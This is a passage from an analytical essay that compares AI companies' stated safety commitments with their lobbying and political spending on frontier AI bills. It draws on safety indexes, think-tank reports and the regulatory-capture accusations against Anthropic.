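| Anthropic | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) |

The institute does not grade Microsoft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same grade for Information Sharing, although OpenAI had endorsed Illinois's audit law, SB 315, and Google's trade association CCIA had opposed it. Reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much these positions on SB 315 affected the grades.

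Policy engagement can't have counted for much in the overall score. If a reviewer weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, it would make up a tenth of that domain and a sixtieth of the overall score. Moving from an F to an A on it would raise a company's overall score by about 0.07 points, and the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is 0.27. The overall grades are therefore nearly useless as a measure of political conduct.

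The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not Anthropic, to align their policy positions with their safety commitments.

It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Anthropic had warned of something similar when it endorsed SB 53, then weakened its own pledge within months.

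### AI Lab Watch and the same facts recorded differently

Stein-Perlman's site lists each company's position on each bill, with links to letters and news reports, but doesn't grade the companies' advocacy. He last updated it in September 2025, so it doesn't cover 2026. Where the two records overlap, they often conflict.

| Conduct | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch, September 2025 |
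|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on SB 1047 | Cautious support | Neutral on the final version |
| OpenAI on SB 53 | No public stance | Opposed |
| Meta on SB 53 | No public stance | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed |
| Leading the Future | Listed under OpenAI | Listed, with the two OpenAI executives involved |
| Meta's own super PACs | Not listed | Listed |

The entries on OpenAI and SB 53 both describe Chris Lehane's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom. The institute quotes the letter but files it under preemption. Transformer read it as a request for "a free pass to ignore California's regulations". Neither entry's label fits well, because Lehane asked for an exemption, not a veto. "No public stance" is the more misleading label because it groups OpenAI with xAI, which had said nothing.

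The institute also treats trade associations inconsistently. On SB 53, it counts TechNet's opposition against Google but records no stance for Meta, although both companies belong to CCIA, which had registered a position of "oppose unless amended". On SB 315, it counts CCIA's opposition against both companies.

The index's record of political money has a larger gap. OpenAI's entry includes Greg Brockman's personal role in Leading the Future and the network's claim to have raised $125 million, but Meta's entry leaves out the committees that Meta funds directly. The index also omits OpenAI's support for SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield. A reader who relied on the index alone would conclude that OpenAI was the most involved in election spending, although Meta was the one spending company money on candidates.

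Both records can list private lobbying only once it becomes public, as OpenAI's effort to weaken the EU AI Act did. Stein-Perlman's impression is that the companies resist regulation more in private than in public. This is unconfirmed but plausible, since a company has little reason to publicise unpopular requests.

### What the assessors want

The Future of Life Institute is itself an advocate in this debate. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI rules, according to a notice published with its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. The institute says it chose its reviewers partly for their lack of conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 and received a subpoena from OpenAI. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged Newsom to sign SB 53 in a press release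 on the California State Senate website.

These commitments also affect how the index scores companies. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators give companies marks for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing the October 2025 statement it organised against developing superintelligence. The scale also treats support for regulation as good conduct in general, so a company that opposed a badly drafted bill because it would make people less safe could lose marks.

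There is less sign of bias towards donors. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and xAI came seventh of nine.

Stein-Perlman similarly doubted that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would make much difference, though he deferred somewhat to experts who were more hopeful. An assessor who thinks transparency laws achieve little will give a company little credit for backing one. His doubts affect how harshly he sums up the entries, but they don't undermine the entries themselves, most of which anyone can check against the linked letters.

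### CSIS on which bills survive

Caroli and Mehta compared nine frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The frameworks were six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal.

All nine ask developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Stricter ideas, such as shutdown requirements, bans on risky releases and mandatory audits, mostly disappeared. Caroli and Mehta concluded that the most demanding versions "failed to gain traction", while modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law. They ranked Anthropic's proposal and the Seoul commitments as the lightest of the nine. They were surprised that Anthropic's was the only one without security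 measures to protect models from theft. They added that a company may prefer light rules for flexibility without wanting less safety.

The pattern is real, but "failed to gain traction" describes it poorly. SB 1047 passed both chambers of California's legislature, and the strict version of the RAISE Act passed both of New York's. Governors then stopped or rewrote them, at the stage where lobbying is hardest to see. The sample is also small. Of the six state bills, three had become law, Newsom had vetoed one, and those in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending.

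Illinois is the exception that Caroli and Mehta acknowledge, and it may be the most informative case. SB 315, which requires outside audits, passed with endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the trade group CCIA opposed it. One bill can't establish a pattern, but strict provisions may have a better chance when the leading developers disagree with their industry's trade groups than when the industry is united.

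Caroli and Mehta attribute the similarity between laws and industry practice to "coevolution", in which companies shaped the laws and the laws shaped company practice. A handful of companies commented on every proposal, the same academics advised several governments, and SB 53 became a template once it had passed. Companies seem to have moved first on safety frameworks, since Anthropic adopted one in 2023, before any state bill required it. But a legislature may copy an existing practice because it is useful and known to be feasible, and not as a concession to industry.

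### Research on lobbying and capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules or influences regulators to serve its own interests at the public's expense. A captured government may leave the industry alone, or it may impose rules that established companies can bear and newcomers can't.

Academic work on AI has dealt mostly with how companies gain influence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions politicians consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The counts reflect which channels experts notice and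 don't measure how often each one changes a law.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and How Is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?*, applied a standard theory of policymaking, in which a new policy becomes possible when a recognised problem, a workable solution and a favourable political mood come together. They argued that large technology companies now influence all three at once and also control the technology that creates the problem. Their argument is theoretical, so it can't show whether a particular amendment came from a particular company.

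Spending data doesn't settle whether developers' conduct matches their words. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) put AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million, but any such total depends on which spending the analyst counts as AI lobbying.

A more promising method is to compare a company's requests with successive versions of a bill, as is possible with Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, though several groups may have asked for the same change.

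### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came from David Sacks, a venture investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, described his fear of increasingly capable AI systems.

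Dario Amodei replied a week later, pointing out that SB 53's revenue threshold exempted smaller companies from its main duties. He said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and repeated that Anthropic preferred a federal standard.

Sacks was wrong to hold Anthropic responsible for the state bills. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025, most of which had nothing to do with frontier safety. Anthropic had pushed to weaken SB 1047, and Clark had criticised the RAISE Act. Sacks also had an interest in discrediting Anthropic, because the administration wanted to override state AI laws and the company had opposed the moratorium.

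His claim about motive is harder to dismiss. SB 53 was a small burden for Anthropic, which already published a safety framework, and a larger one for rivals that disclosed less. CSIS noted that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, all made by OpenAI and xAI. By that list, the law would apply to two of Anthropic's competitors but not to Anthropic. But the list is probably incomplete, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, which strongly suggests it thought the law applied to it.

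The revenue threshold counts against Sacks's theory. It exempts well-funded start-ups with little income. These are the most likely new competitors, and a company trying to keep newcomers out would have wanted them covered.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, made a similar accusation in February 2026 without naming a company. According to the Future of Life Institute, he argued that some large companies exaggerate extreme risks to win rules that shut out smaller competitors. Mistral is one of those smaller competitors, and it came last in the index. Neither fact makes him wrong, but his claim, like Sacks's, needs to be tested by checking whether the rules these companies support burden newcomers.

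### Does Anthropic resist rules beyond transparency?

Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint. Stein-Perlman wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was more reasonable than its rivals but basically opposed any regulation beyond transparency.

That was a fair description of how Anthropic had handled SB 1047 and SB 53.

The description no longer fits Anthropic's stated positions. By June 2026 the company had endorsed SB 315, including its mandatory audits, and Amodei was calling for regulators who could block a model's release. But Anthropic's support for binding limits is still mostly untested. SB 315, the strictest state law it has endorsed, lets developers decide what their frameworks contain and whether to release a model. The federal FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, which is close to what Amodei proposed, but the sponsors did not quote Anthropic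 among the bill's supporters. Axios reported that Anthropic also lobbied on AI safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, but what it asked for isn't public.

Anthropic also weakened its own pledge to pause in the same year that it asked for the government to have the power to stop releases. Critics can call this hypocrisy, but a company might also do this if it believed that pausing alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead, while a law would bind everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, from general release and gave access only to vetted organisations. As CSIS noted, no authority could have forced it to do so, which is some evidence for the more charitable explanation.

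### Which explanation fits which company

Several explanations for the companies' conduct fit most of their public statements. Cases in which these explanations predict different behaviour can distinguish between them.

A company that sincerely prefers federal rules should accept from Congress the duties it rejects from a state, and should oppose overriding state laws without replacing them. Anthropic meets the second condition. OpenAI met neither in March 2025, when it asked the White House for relief from state rules and proposed a purely voluntary federal scheme. It did better in September 2026, when it backed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act. Google asked for preemption while proposing that federal evaluations stay voluntary, which looks more like a preference for fewer rules than for federal ones. A public position from Google on the FRONTIER Act would be the clearest test of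 this.

If cost and competition drive a company's position, it should object most to provisions that burden it more than its rivals, and object less as compliance gets cheaper. Meta's complaint about SB 1047 fits this pattern, because the bill would have most burdened developers that publish their model weights. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition rejected any version of SB 1047, but the Chamber only asked for amendments to the milder SB 53. Cost doesn't easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed audits in Illinois, although an audit is cheap for companies of their size and may reassure customers.

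Fear of losing to China should make a company object to rules that delay training or release, but care much less about rules that require it to publish documents. That fear is therefore a reasonable explanation for some of the opposition to SB 1047, under which a court could have blocked a release, but a weak one for opposition to SB 53. The same companies already face wider duties in Europe, where the law, CSIS found, covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. A company worried about China should also want strict controls on chip exports there. Anthropic did, and it also opposed the moratorium, so worrying about China doesn't require opposing state safety laws.

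A company that wants rules to keep out competitors should favour requirements with fixed costs that newcomers would struggle to afford, such as licences or audits by a few approved firms, and oppose public help for small developers to meet them. A company that mainly fears a catastrophe would want rules to depend on how dangerous a model is, and wouldn't mind if the government paid for newcomers' tests. Both would support audits, so endorsing SB 315 doesn't show which motive a company has. The design of the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are reportedly creating would be better evidence.

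Executives may also act apart from their companies. OpenAI says Brockman's donations were separate from the company, but Lehane advised him, so the separation is incomplete. Musk endorsed SB 1047, yet xAI has taken no public position on any later frontier law. At Google, the people who build the models differ from the people who run the parent company. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has compared AI to nuclear energy, and his chief scientist for artificial general intelligence, Shane Legg, has said that AI can and should be regulated. Sundar Pichai told a summit in Paris in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The Future of Life Institute lists all these statements under Google DeepMind, but Google does the lobbying. Hassabis and Legg may be sincere and still have little say over what Google's lobbyists or CCIA ask of legislators.
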